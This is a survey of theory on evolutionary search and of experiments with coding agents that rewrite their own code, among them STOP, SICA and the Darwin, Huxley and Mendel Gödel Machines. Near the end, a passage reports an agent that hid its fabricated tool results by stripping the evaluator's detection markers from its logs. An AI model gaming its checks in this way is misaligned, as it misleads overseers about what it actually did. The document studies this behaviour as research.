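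Crossover achieves nothing if the parents are identical, so its benefit depends on how varied the population is. *Escaping Local Optima using Crossover with Emergent or Reinforced Diversity* (Dang, Friedrich and colleagues, 2016) compares several ways of keeping the population varied. One of them, fitness sharing, lowers the score of a string that resembles others in the population. For a valley of width 4, the expected number of evaluations grows as follows.

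| Method | Growth with the length *n* |
|---|---|
| One parent, mutation only | n<sup>4</sup> |
| Population, mutation only | n<sup>4</sup> |
| Population with crossover | at most n<sup>3</sup> log n |
| Crossover with fitness sharing, or islands | at most n log n |

These bounds assume a well-chosen population size. Jansen and Wegener first proved that crossover helps on Jump, but only for crossover so rare that the result has little relevance to the algorithms people use. Dang and colleagues showed that even frequent crossover, followed by mutation, can create variety. *Achieving Tight O(4<sup>k</sup>) Runtime Bounds on Jump<sub>k</sub>* (2024) proved that a population can evolve to be almost as varied as possible, which reduces the expected time to the order of 4<sup>k</sup>.

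Jump suits crossover unusually well, because any two strings at the edge with different zeros contain each other's missing pieces. Two agents that have specialised in different ways, by contrast, may be incompatible. A language model that sees both programs can try to reconcile them, which random crossover cannot, but the theorems do not cover that case. *An Extended Jump Functions Benchmark for the Analysis of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2021) also points out that only a small minority of the theory's results concern problems with real local optima.

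### Accepting worse versions with one lineage

A single lineage can cross a valley without an archive if it sometimes accepts a worse version. The Metropolis algorithm accepts every child that scores at least as well as its parent, and accepts a child that scores δ lower with probability e<sup>−δ/T</sup>. Raising *T*, called the temperature, makes it more likely to accept a worse child. Simulated annealing uses the same rule but lowers the temperature over the run.

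With a temperature of 2, this rule solves the agent example in about 9 rounds, slightly faster than the archive. It then stays at 60 for over 500 rounds on average, because leaving means losing at least 10 points. However, the temperature has to suit the depth of the valleys, which nobody running a real agent would know in advance. At 0.5 the rule takes about 69 rounds, and at 20 it reaches 60 quickly but leaves it after about two rounds.

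Doerr, El Ghazi El Houssaini and colleagues (2023) proved in *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* that, even at the best temperature, the Metropolis algorithm is slower than the (1+1) EA on most Cliff functions. On these functions, the score rises, drops once by a fixed amount and then rises all the way to the optimum. They look ideal for the Metropolis algorithm because it only needs to accept one bad step.

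This is because the Metropolis algorithm usually climbs back up the cliff after the drop. If the string has 100 bits and the cliff is at 90 ones, the string has 91 ones after the drop. The algorithm then flips one bit at random. Of the 100 possible flips, 91 turn a one into a zero and return it to the top, which it always accepts because the score there is higher. Only the other 9 lead onwards. A higher temperature makes the drop more likely, but it also makes the algorithm slide back down the next slope. The (1+1) EA avoids the problem by flipping several bits at once, which lets it cross the dip in one step.

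The Metropolis algorithm generally did well when Doerr and colleagues gave it these larger mutations in preliminary experiments. This version is closer to a language model, which can rewrite many lines in one edit. *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution* (2015) proves a related result for a process modelled on natural evolution, which can also accept a worse string. On Cliff functions with a large drop of size *d*, this process is faster than the (1+1) EA by a factor that grows exponentially with *d*. The proven bound on its running time is still n<sup>d</sup> divided by that factor, so the problem remains very hard.

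On some problems, accepting worse solutions works much better than rejecting them. On one of these, simulated annealing succeeds in a reasonable time, while the Metropolis algorithm fails at every fixed temperature. But researchers constructed most of these problems to show a difference between two particular algorithms, and Doerr and colleagues warn against drawing general lessons from them.

### How a population collapses, and how islands help

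A population can lose its variety and then search like a single lineage while using more computation. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) illustrates this with TwoMax, a function whose score is the number of ones or the number of zeros in a bit string, whichever is larger. It has two equally high peaks at opposite ends of the search space, and the task is to find both.

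A plain population of moderate size almost never ends up with strings on both peaks. Once one string reaches a peak, its copies push out the lower-scoring strings that are still climbing the other. Forbidding duplicates does not help, because strings that differ from the best string by a single bit take over instead. Forbidding equal scores also fails. In both cases, the survivors differ from one another but are all on the same peak's slope.

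Making each child compete only with its own parent solves the problem. The lineages then cannot replace one another, and each is equally likely to climb either side. With five lineages, the chance of finding both peaks is at least 94%. This is close to running five independent searches, and it works because the starting points are random and the first few steps decide the outcome. Restarts could not help the agent in the example because it always started from the same version.

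An archive that never deletes anything cannot collapse in quite this way. But if the search favours high-scoring versions when choosing what to edit, and most of those versions belong to one family, nearly all edits will still go to that family.

Independent runs also work poorly when a problem requires a long series of correct decisions. Sudholt describes a problem, built with Lässig, with *b* blocks. In each block the algorithm is about equally likely to drift towards a good or a bad choice, and a bad choice soon becomes practically irreversible. A single run therefore makes every choice correctly with a probability of about 2<sup>−b</sup>. With 20 blocks, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent runs succeeds is only about 0.1%. A single large population doesn't help either, because all its members soon make the same choice.

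Islands can solve this problem efficiently. Each island runs a separate search for a while, and then the islands exchange their best strings. At each exchange, strings from islands where the search made good choices replace those on some islands where it made bad ones, so the next decision again starts from several good positions. FunSearch similarly refills its worst islands from its best ones.

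The benefit of using islands depends on how often they exchange solutions. In another of Sudholt's examples, an algorithm must trace a route that uses every connection in a network exactly once, and one early choice determines whether it finishes quickly. If the islands exchange solutions too often, the first island's choice spreads to all the others before they can try the alternative, so even a very large number of islands brings little speed-up. The proof for the block problem also assumes an exchange interval that fits the length of the blocks, which the designer of a real system would not know.

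### Keeping versions because they are different

Score-based selection discards stepping stones by design. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, proposed to ignore the score entirely and reward candidates for behaving in new ways. Their method, novelty search, measures how far a candidate's behaviour lies from the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries. The average of those distances is its novelty,

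ρ(x) = (1/k) [dist(x, μ<sub>1</sub>) + … + dist(x, μ<sub>k</sub>)]

where μ<sub>1</sub> to μ<sub>k</sub> are the nearest neighbours. The most novel candidates become parents.

They tested this on small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The score-based search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, which drew them into dead ends beside it. Novelty search rewarded them for finishing where few others had finished. Both searches used the same evolutionary algorithm and settings. In a maze of medium difficulty, both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and the score-based search about 56,000. In a harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the score-based search in 3. A search that chose parents at random succeeded in 4.

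The score-based search kept a population of 250 rather than a single lineage, and it protected new network structures from competition, but it still got stuck in 37 of 40 runs. A population can preserve variety that doesn't help the search get past the obstacle it faces.

Novelty search has the opposite weakness, since there may be endless ways to be different and useless. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, robots could count as novel by driving off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly more than the 2 for score-based search. The results also depend on how behaviour is defined. When they described each robot only by its score, robots in different places counted as the same if they were equally far from the goal, and novelty search solved the enclosed maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

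*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, an algorithm that combines the two aims. The user chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell holds the best candidate found so far with those features. In every round, the algorithm picks a random occupied cell, makes a modified copy of its candidate and finds the cell that matches the copy's features. The copy is stored there if the cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the current occupant. A tall robot is therefore not discarded just because a short one is faster.

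Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that had to detect patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel image. Over 20 runs of each method, with the same number of evaluations, MAP-Elites found better networks than a traditional evolutionary algorithm, even when they compared only the best network from each run. They also traced the ancestry of four networks in the grid and found that the lines of descent often passed through many distant cells, so networks with quite different features had served as stepping stones. Mouret and Clune call their data preliminary, and they think MAP-Elites probably did better because the task misleads a search that only pursues higher scores.

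In the agent example, a grid with one feature for change A and another for change B would keep all four versions in separate cells. Once the three lower cells were full, choosing parents at random would reach 60 in about 3 rounds. If the only feature were code length, and the versions had similar lengths, they would share a cell, and the original version, at 50, would keep out both versions with a single change. If the grid had thousands of occupied cells, the loop would rarely choose either single-change version as a parent.

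Kravatskiy and colleagues offer slight evidence that extra variety may not help when a language model writes the edits. Their outer loop stored programs using MAP-Elites with the score as the only feature, so it could keep lower-scoring programs but not two different designs with similar scores. In preliminary trials they added islands and, in some cases, code complexity as a second feature. They found no benefit and went back to the simpler version, which still found record packings.

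## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

### STOP and the strength of the model

Zelikman and colleagues ran STOP in 2023, mostly on GPT-4, so its scores are now out of date. The study is still useful because they repeated the experiment with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, and got the opposite result from the one with GPT-4.

The test task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A hidden rule selects some of the positions in a string of ten bits and labels the string by whether those positions contain an odd or an even number of ones. A program receives labeled example strings, some with wrong labels, and has to predict the labels of new ones. While the improver rewrote itself, the model had access to the improver's code but not to the puzzle, so it could not tailor the code to that task.

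With GPT-4, the average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds. It fell with the weaker models, and only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5 often proposed sensible methods, such as a genetic algorithm, but its code was too simple or wrong. Some of its changes did little harm to a short solution but broke the improver, which is longer. Other runs settled on an improver that returned its input unchanged. Such an improver can score better than others when most proposed changes make things worse, but it can never produce a new version of itself.

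After ten rounds, one of GPT-4's improvers kept the three best solutions it had found and sometimes tried more exploratory changes. It was thus running a small population search, even though the loop that produced it kept only one improver at a time. Zelikman and colleagues note that keeping only one probably biases the search, but they did not test keeping several.

An improver from the parity runs also beat the starting improver on five other tasks. The score rose from 21% to 75% on a logic problem called 3-SAT, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem. The starting improver was a weak baseline because it stopped after one batch of edits. A hand-written loop that kept building on the best edit scored 64.2% on the parity task, compared with about 61% for the starting improver. Zelikman and colleagues did not think STOP's scaffolds were better than those of human experts.

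### A coding agent that edits its own codebase

STOP's improver was a short program that worked on small puzzles. In 2025, Robeyns and colleagues applied the same idea to a full coding agent called SICA, which ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The starting version could already run commands, overwrite files and hand work to sub-agents, and a separate model call checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck.

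SICA follows the best-so-far rule. Cost and speed count towards the score, and the agent loses half its score on any problem that hits the five-minute time limit. The benchmarks were 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, 50 competition-style problems from LiveCodeBench, and two sets that the researchers had the agent build, one on editing files and one on finding where a name is defined in a codebase.

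| Round | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | File editing | Finding definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 65% | 82% | 35% |
| 4 | 38% | 54% | 88% | 31% |
| 9 | 47% | 61% | 88% | 40% |
| 14 | 53% | 67% | 94% | 34% |
| 15 | 51% | 71% | 91% | 40% |

The headline result, a rise from 17% to 53% on SWE-bench Verified, is the largest gain in the table. The plain average of the four scores rose from 50% to 63% over the 15 rounds.

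Most of the useful additions were tools. The starting agent had to rewrite a whole file to change one line, so it soon wrote tools that changed only the relevant lines. In round 9 it added a tool that finds definitions by analysing the structure of Python code. Part of the improvement came from removing the starting agent's handicap. Robeyns and colleagues say that much of the early gain came from faster file editing, and that the short time limit probably made the first scores lower than one would expect from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

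The loop achieved much less on reasoning. In a separate run, Robeyns and colleagues tested the agent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The agent could pass questions to o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that scores 87% and 79% on these tests by itself when set to high effort. The agent as a whole averaged only 76%. Over several rounds it added a symbolic calculator, a verifier and instructions for systematic reasoning, but these helped little, and the main agent often just handed the question to o3-mini. Scores fell after some of the additions meant to encourage reasoning. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that these interrupted the chain of thought o3-mini had learned to produce in training. They did not test this explanation, but the scores show that a model with a scaffold can perform worse than the model alone.

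Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA only with the best-so-far rule, so their results don't show whether that rule was a good choice. They noticed that early ideas strongly influenced later ones. If the agent began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, it tended to keep proposing variations on it. This looks like single-lineage bias, but the agent also reads its records of earlier versions, so old ideas could have shaped new ones through the prompt, whichever version was the parent.

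### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues started the Darwin Gödel Machine from a deliberately simple agent with two tools. One ran commands, and the other could only view or overwrite a whole file. In each round, the system draws a parent agent from its archive of agents. A separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes a general improvement, which the parent makes to a copy of its own code. The system tests the new version on 10 tasks. If the new version can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive and tests it on about 50 more. On SWE-bench, the system tests the strongest versions on a total of 200 tasks.

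The chance of choosing a version as the parent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is its score, from 0 to 1, and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours versions that the system has not used much. For example, a version that scores 50% and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. A version that scores 30% and has none gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker one.

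The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. As with SICA, many of the changes gave the agent better tools. It could then view part of a file and replace one piece of text without rewriting the rest. It also began to make several attempts at a task and use another model call to pick the best. One edit made it try again if its answer was empty or changed only test files.

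Two versions in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, produced at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but later descendants beat every earlier version. Zhang and colleagues present these two versions as stepping stones because the best-so-far rule would have discarded them. The winning path went through them, but this doesn't show that they were necessary. A best-so-far loop would have spent those rounds on other edits to a better-scoring parent, and it might have found the same tools that way. A small drop in score can also be due to chance in testing.

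Zhang and colleagues also credit the archive with letting the system implement the same idea in several ways. The system tried different designs for a more precise editing tool, and their scores differed greatly. But a loop that follows the best-so-far rule can also retry an idea without an archive, because it returns to the same parent after a failed edit.

The improvements partly carried over to other models. Zhang and colleagues replaced the model in both the starting agent and the best agent, without further search.

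| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, full set | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, full set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, full set | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

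On SWE-bench, the new scaffold helped all three models, the newer Claude model most. With the starting agent, that model had done no better than its predecessor, which suggests that the crude tools were limiting both. On Polyglot, the two Claude models each gained little more than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues count this as transfer too, but it is more likely that the Polyglot search mostly fixed problems that o3-mini had with the starting agent and the Claude models did not.

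The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. Apparently, tools for working in large codebases also helped with small exercises, but those developed on the exercises were less useful in large codebases.

### How much the archive adds

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions. One kept the archive but always used the starting agent as the editor. The other two let agents edit themselves but changed how the system chose the parent.

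| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Self-editing, archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Self-editing, best-so-far rule | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed editor, archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Self-editing, latest-version rule | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The paper's main text compares the archive only with the latest-version rule, labelled "DGM w/o open-ended exploration". Under that rule, the system gained three percentage points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. This is strong evidence against ignoring scores, but it doesn't show that a self-improvement loop needs a population.

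The best-so-far result, reported in an appendix, is the relevant one for that question. On both benchmarks, the best-so-far rule achieved about two-thirds of the archive's gain. Letting a single lineage return to its best version therefore removes more than half of the gap between the latest-version rule and the archive.

*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) concludes from these comparisons that the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on a population-like process, since neither single-lineage version could compete with it. But the latest-version system did not select for higher scores, so its failure is weak evidence for this conclusion. The main evidence is the gap between the archive and the best-so-far rule, about ten percentage points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot.

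That gap may be real. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. If best-so-far runs vary as little, an equally good method would be very unlikely to score 30.0%. However, they report only one best-so-far run, and a search that depends heavily on its early edits might vary more. On Polyglot, the difference between 38% and 30% is four tasks out of 50. On SWE-bench, a version had to score above 40% on the first 60 tasks before it could be tested on all 200, so the 39.7% probably comes from the smaller set. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that the full system "significantly outperforms" its baselines, but they report no significance test and no repeated baseline runs.

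The systems also had the same number of rounds but different budgets. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the runs with a fixed editor and with the latest-version rule cost about $10,000 each. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so a system that produces more working agents costs more to run. For the price of the full run, a researcher could have run either baseline twice and kept the better result.

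A later experiment found a much smaller advantage for keeping an archive. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) gave SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive, the same starting agent and up to 800 task evaluations each. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 53.3% on SWE-bench tasks, compared with 50.0% for SICA, and 27.1% on Polyglot, compared with 25.4%. The SWE-bench gap was small even though SICA's run broke down before it had used half its evaluations.

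In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues improved on the statistics of the original comparison by using five runs per method and significance tests. When the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, the median test score was 0.710 with an archive and 0.0 without one. When it was to design reward functions for training a simulated robot, the median was 0.372 with an archive and 0.116 without one. Both differences were statistically significant. But the system without an archive again followed the latest-version rule, so the new runs did not test the best-so-far rule either.

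### Why unselected edits led nowhere

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, re-analysed the public logs of the original runs and found that the average edit barely changed the score. On SWE-bench, the average change from parent to child was +1.1 percentage points in the full system, −0.7 with the fixed editor and +0.1 under the latest-version rule. Out of 58 tasks, a typical edit in the full system fixed about seven and broke about six others.

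With edits like these, a loop that accepts every change will mostly drift without improving. But if it can return to earlier successes, it can improve even though the average edit doesn't help. A simulation by He set the average true effect of the edits to zero but kept each run's measured spread of effects, share of working children and rule for choosing parents.

| System | Best score in the real run | Median best score in the simulation |
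|---|---|---|
| Self-editing, archive | 50% | 51% |
| Fixed editor, archive | 39% | 44% |
| Self-editing, latest-version rule | 23% | 24% |

The simulation's settings came from the runs it was meant to explain, so the match shows only that selection could have produced the results. The logs also contain no best-so-far run, so the analysis cannot show whether selection requires an archive.

### Whether better agents make better edits

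The fixed editor lets us test whether self-improvement compounds. It had the same archive as the full system, but the starting agent wrote every edit. Its scores rose early in the SWE-bench run but soon levelled off. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the full system did better because its agents became better at modifying themselves.

The logs give little support to that explanation. He found no sign that higher-scoring parents made more useful edits in the full system's SWE-bench run. The estimated relationship was slightly negative but also compatible with no relationship.

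Showing the agent's failures to o1 did not lead to targeted repairs. In 12 of 145 edits, the new version solved the task that had prompted the edit, while about 16 would be expected if the choice of task made no difference. The analysis would very probably have detected a doubling of the repair rate. Early in one run, o1 responded to three different failures with the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines. The instructions asked o1 for general improvements rather than targeted repairs, but the result still means that the edits responded less to particular failures than the design suggests.

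The full system differed most clearly from the one with a fixed editor in how often an edit left the agent able to edit code. In the full system, 51.3% of new SWE-bench agents could still do so, compared with 32.5% under the fixed editor. Over 80 rounds, that is about 41 usable agents instead of 26. Self-editing may therefore have helped by producing more versions to select from, even if the average version was hardly better than its parent. This is an improvement in the agents' ability to modify themselves, but a more modest one than the ability to find better and better ideas would be.

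Zhang and colleagues tested editing skill more directly in *Hyperagents*. They used agents from earlier runs as fixed editors on an unfamiliar task, building a program that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Some editors came from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to the earlier tasks, and after 50 rounds these had achieved almost nothing. Editors from the newer system, in which agents can also rewrite the procedure for choosing what to change, made large gains. In a further comparison, nearly all of the benefit came from the part of the agent that writes edits.

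This is better evidence of a transferable editing skill than anything in the original runs. However, the starting program scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain probably came from learning to format answers correctly. Zhang and colleagues say that the results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Scores during the search and afterwards

Repeatedly picking the best of many versions on the same tasks tends to overstate progress, because it favours versions that were lucky in testing and may also favour changes that suit those particular tasks. In the Polyglot run, the starting agent scored 14.0% on the 50 search tasks and 14.2% on the full benchmark. The best agent scored 38.0% and 30.7%, a gain of 24 percentage points on the search tasks but only 16.5 on the full benchmark. The full benchmark includes the search tasks, so the gain on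 tasks outside the search set was probably a little smaller than 16.5 points.

The size of this effect varies, and in *Hyperagents* the search tasks overstated progress only slightly. Over five Polyglot runs, the median score was 34.0% on the search tasks and 26.7% on the full benchmark, but the starting agent also did worse on the full benchmark, with 8.4% instead of 14.0%. The gains were therefore 20.0 and 18.3 percentage points.

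Zhang and colleagues did not run a comparable check on unused SWE-bench tasks. The 200 tasks behind the 50.0% score also helped determine which agents became parents. The best evidence that the SWE-bench gains were real is that the same agent doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot, which was not used to develop it.

A loop can also raise its score by exploiting the evaluator. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop an agent from inventing the results of tools it had never run. The evaluator detected invented results by looking for markers in the agent's output. After two edits, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers from its logs, but it still invented results. The agent could not see the code that checked for markers, and the researchers found that this kind of cheating was more common when it could.

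A cruder example occurred by accident in STOP, when one program returned its predictions in an unexpected format and the scoring code gave it an accuracy of over 1,000%. That score is obviously wrong even without a held-out test, but a plausible false score would be much harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues manually inspected the logs and code changes from the main runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and found no sign that agents had memorised the tests.

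### Beyond 80 rounds

Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, describes the results more optimistically than the paper does. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, such systems improve themselves more as they receive more compute, but the experiments support this only up to 80 rounds. Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether the system would keep improving in a longer run, and they expect further progress to require better reasoning and more efficient use of computation.

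Starting from a very simple agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine roughly caught up with what human engineers had built around the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored 50.0%, while OpenHands scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. In April 2025, OpenHands was the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced.

This is an impressive result for an automatic process, but it doesn't tell us much about how far the process can go. An agent that can only overwrite whole files has obvious improvements available, and the loop found several of them. Further gains would have required less obvious ones. To learn whether the loop can find those, someone would have to start it from an agent as good as OpenHands, or run it well past 80 rounds, and then test the result on tasks that weren't used in the search.

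## Choosing which agent version to modify next

A benchmark score measures how well an agent does its tasks now, but the purpose of choosing a parent is to produce good descendants. The best-so-far rule selects the parent by score alone. The Darwin Gödel Machine also gives preference to agents with few children, but it still uses a high score as a sign of promise. Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent's score predicts how well its descendants do, and built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent mainly by how well its descendants have done.

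### Clades

In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, such as the mammals. The clade of a coding agent is the agent itself plus every version that descends from it. Its clade-metaproductivity (CMP) is the expected quality of the best agent that the clade will contain when the budget runs out:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], taken over all agents a′ in the final clade of a

Here U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves. The expectation is over all later edits and choices, so the value also depends on how the system searches afterward.

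Nobody can observe this number during a run. Wang and colleagues estimate it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

estimated CMP = successes in the clade / all evaluations in the clade

Suppose agents A and B have three children each, and the system has tested all eight agents on 20 tasks.

| Agent | Own score | Children's scores | Clade estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12/20 = 60% | 35%, 30%, 25% | 30/80 = 37.5% |
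| B | 9/20 = 45% | 55%, 50%, 50% | 40/80 = 50% |

A has the highest score in the tree, so the best-so-far rule would edit it again, even though all three edits so far have made it worse. B scores lower, but all its children have improved on it, and its clade has a better record than A's.

The estimate averages test results across a clade, whereas CMP depends on the clade's best agent. A clade with one excellent agent and many poor ones therefore gets a low estimate. The harm is smaller because the system tests high-scoring agents more often, which raises the average. The excellent agent also has its own clade, so the system can choose it directly.

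### How the Huxley-Gödel Machine picks a parent

The system uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F))

where *S* and *F* are the successes and failures in the agent's clade. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. The draws centre roughly on the clade's success rate and vary less as tests accumulate, so a clade with few tests still has a reasonable chance, while one with a long record of failure has very little. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the budget that remains. It starts at 1 and grows, which makes the choice less random towards the end of the run.

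In the example, A's draw would beat B's about 6% of the time early in a run, and about 1% of the time halfway through. But every agent in the tree gets a draw, and B's best child, at 55%, would win most often. The Darwin Gödel Machine would also choose that child most often, because the formula of Zhang and colleagues gives it a weight of 0.62 and A a weight of 0.18. The Darwin Gödel Machine lowers A's weight because A has three children, and would do so even if they were all excellent, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine disfavors A because those children did badly.

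SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine test each new agent on a batch of tasks straight away, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine tests one agent on one task at a time. It chooses which agent to test by a similar draw, based only on each agent's own results, so it can stop testing a poor agent early. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. With 800 tests, it can create about 55 agents and test each about 15 times on average. If it ran all 60 tasks on every new agent, as SICA does, 800 tests would cover only 13 agents.

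### How well scores predict descendants

To check the predictions, Wang and colleagues used the finished search trees to find the highest score among each agent's descendants. They then correlated that score with the agent's own score, which the earlier systems rely on, and with the clade estimate. The weighted correlations give more influence to predictions based on more tests.

| Predictor | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
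|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade estimate (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score correlates only weakly with its best descendant's score (0.27 to 0.44) and accounts for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in it. Noise in the scores may explain some of this weakness.

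The clade estimate looks much better, except in the unweighted SWE-bench figures, where its lead is small. However, the test was easier than the system's task during a run. To keep the answer out of the prediction, Wang and colleagues excluded the agent's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant. The correlation therefore measures whether the other branches of a clade tend to do well when the best branch does. It cannot include agents with only one child, because they have no other branches to predict from. The other branches' results may also have come after the best descendant appeared, so the estimate was not a forecast.

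The clade estimate offers no advantage for a newly created agent, because the agent is the only member of its clade and the estimate equals its own score.

### Results with the same number of tests

Wang and colleagues compared the Huxley-Gödel Machine with SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, starting all three from the same agent and limiting each to 800 task evaluations.

| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
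|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | broke down | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine on each benchmark, with one reported result per system. Its advantage in time was much larger, but the researchers had expected it to save time because it runs edits and tests in parallel without waiting for a whole round to finish. A system with a different rule for choosing parents could do the same. Since the Huxley-Gödel Machine changed both how it chooses parents and how it allocates tests, we can't tell from this comparison how much the clades contributed.

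A longer run gives some evidence that the loop can still make progress when it starts from a better agent. With GPT-5 mini as the model, the starting agent solved 53.2% of the full SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and after 8,000 evaluations the best agent solved 61.4%. On tasks the search had not used, from the related benchmark SWE-bench Lite, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by humans, scored about the same on those tasks with the same model (39.6%).

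### The theorem about the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues also prove that anyone who could look up the true CMP of an agent could implement a version of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Only the performance of the final agent counts.
- Tests are repeatable, so the expected result does not depend on when a test takes place or what came before it.
- The budget is finite and known, and each self-modification uses up one unit.
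- Searching for proofs costs nothing, and the machine has full knowledge of how agents will be valued.

In this setting, the machine has one parent and one child and must choose which to continue from. It can never return to an agent it has rejected, so everything it can still achieve after choosing an agent lies in that agent's clade. The agent's CMP is therefore exactly the value of choosing it. The machine chooses the agent with the higher CMP, or keeps the parent if the two are equal.

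The assumptions remove much of what made the original problem hard. Wang and colleagues explain that Schmidhuber's machine runs only once and can't repeat a trial, and that its search for proofs takes time it could use to earn reward. The theorem also doesn't show that pooled test results estimate CMP well.

The theorem helps explain why it is useful to keep a population of agent versions. The machine in the theorem follows a single lineage, which works because it has accurate information about what each choice will lead to. A real loop has only estimates, and keeping old versions lets it recover when an estimate is wrong.

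### Edits that compare tasks or lineages

A better choice of parent is of little use if the edits are poor. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of choosing parents but change what the model reads before it writes an edit. In the earlier system, each edit responded to one agent's failure on one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine still makes such edits, and adds two other kinds:

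- **Multi-task edits** use the same agent's attempts at two tasks, so that the model can look for a weakness behind both.
- **Cross-lineage edits** use attempts at the same task by agents from two different lineages. If only one of them solved the task, the other tries to adopt whatever made the difference.

In a cross-lineage edit, an agent adapts useful behaviour from another agent to its own codebase rather than copying the code. This avoids the incompatible parts that a random mixture of two programs might contain. Agents can learn from each other this way only if they have attempted the same tasks, so the system prioritises testing agents on tasks that another agent has failed.

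A simple model shows why more evidence could help. Suppose a task depends on five parts of an agent, and one is broken. If the editor knows only that the task failed, it has a one-in-five chance of picking the broken part. If a second task that depends on only two of those parts fails for the same reason, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their simulations, the advantage vanished when the extra evidence did not make a successful repair more likely, so the model alone cannot show that real agents benefit.

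They therefore compared the two systems with the same starting agent, the same model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and the same budget of 200 evaluations and 24 new agents. On Polyglot, they also ran versions without one of the new kinds of edit.

| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 68.3% | 50.8% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 78.3% | 93.2% |
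| Without multi-task edits | – | 79.7% |
| Without cross-lineage edits | – | 74.6% |

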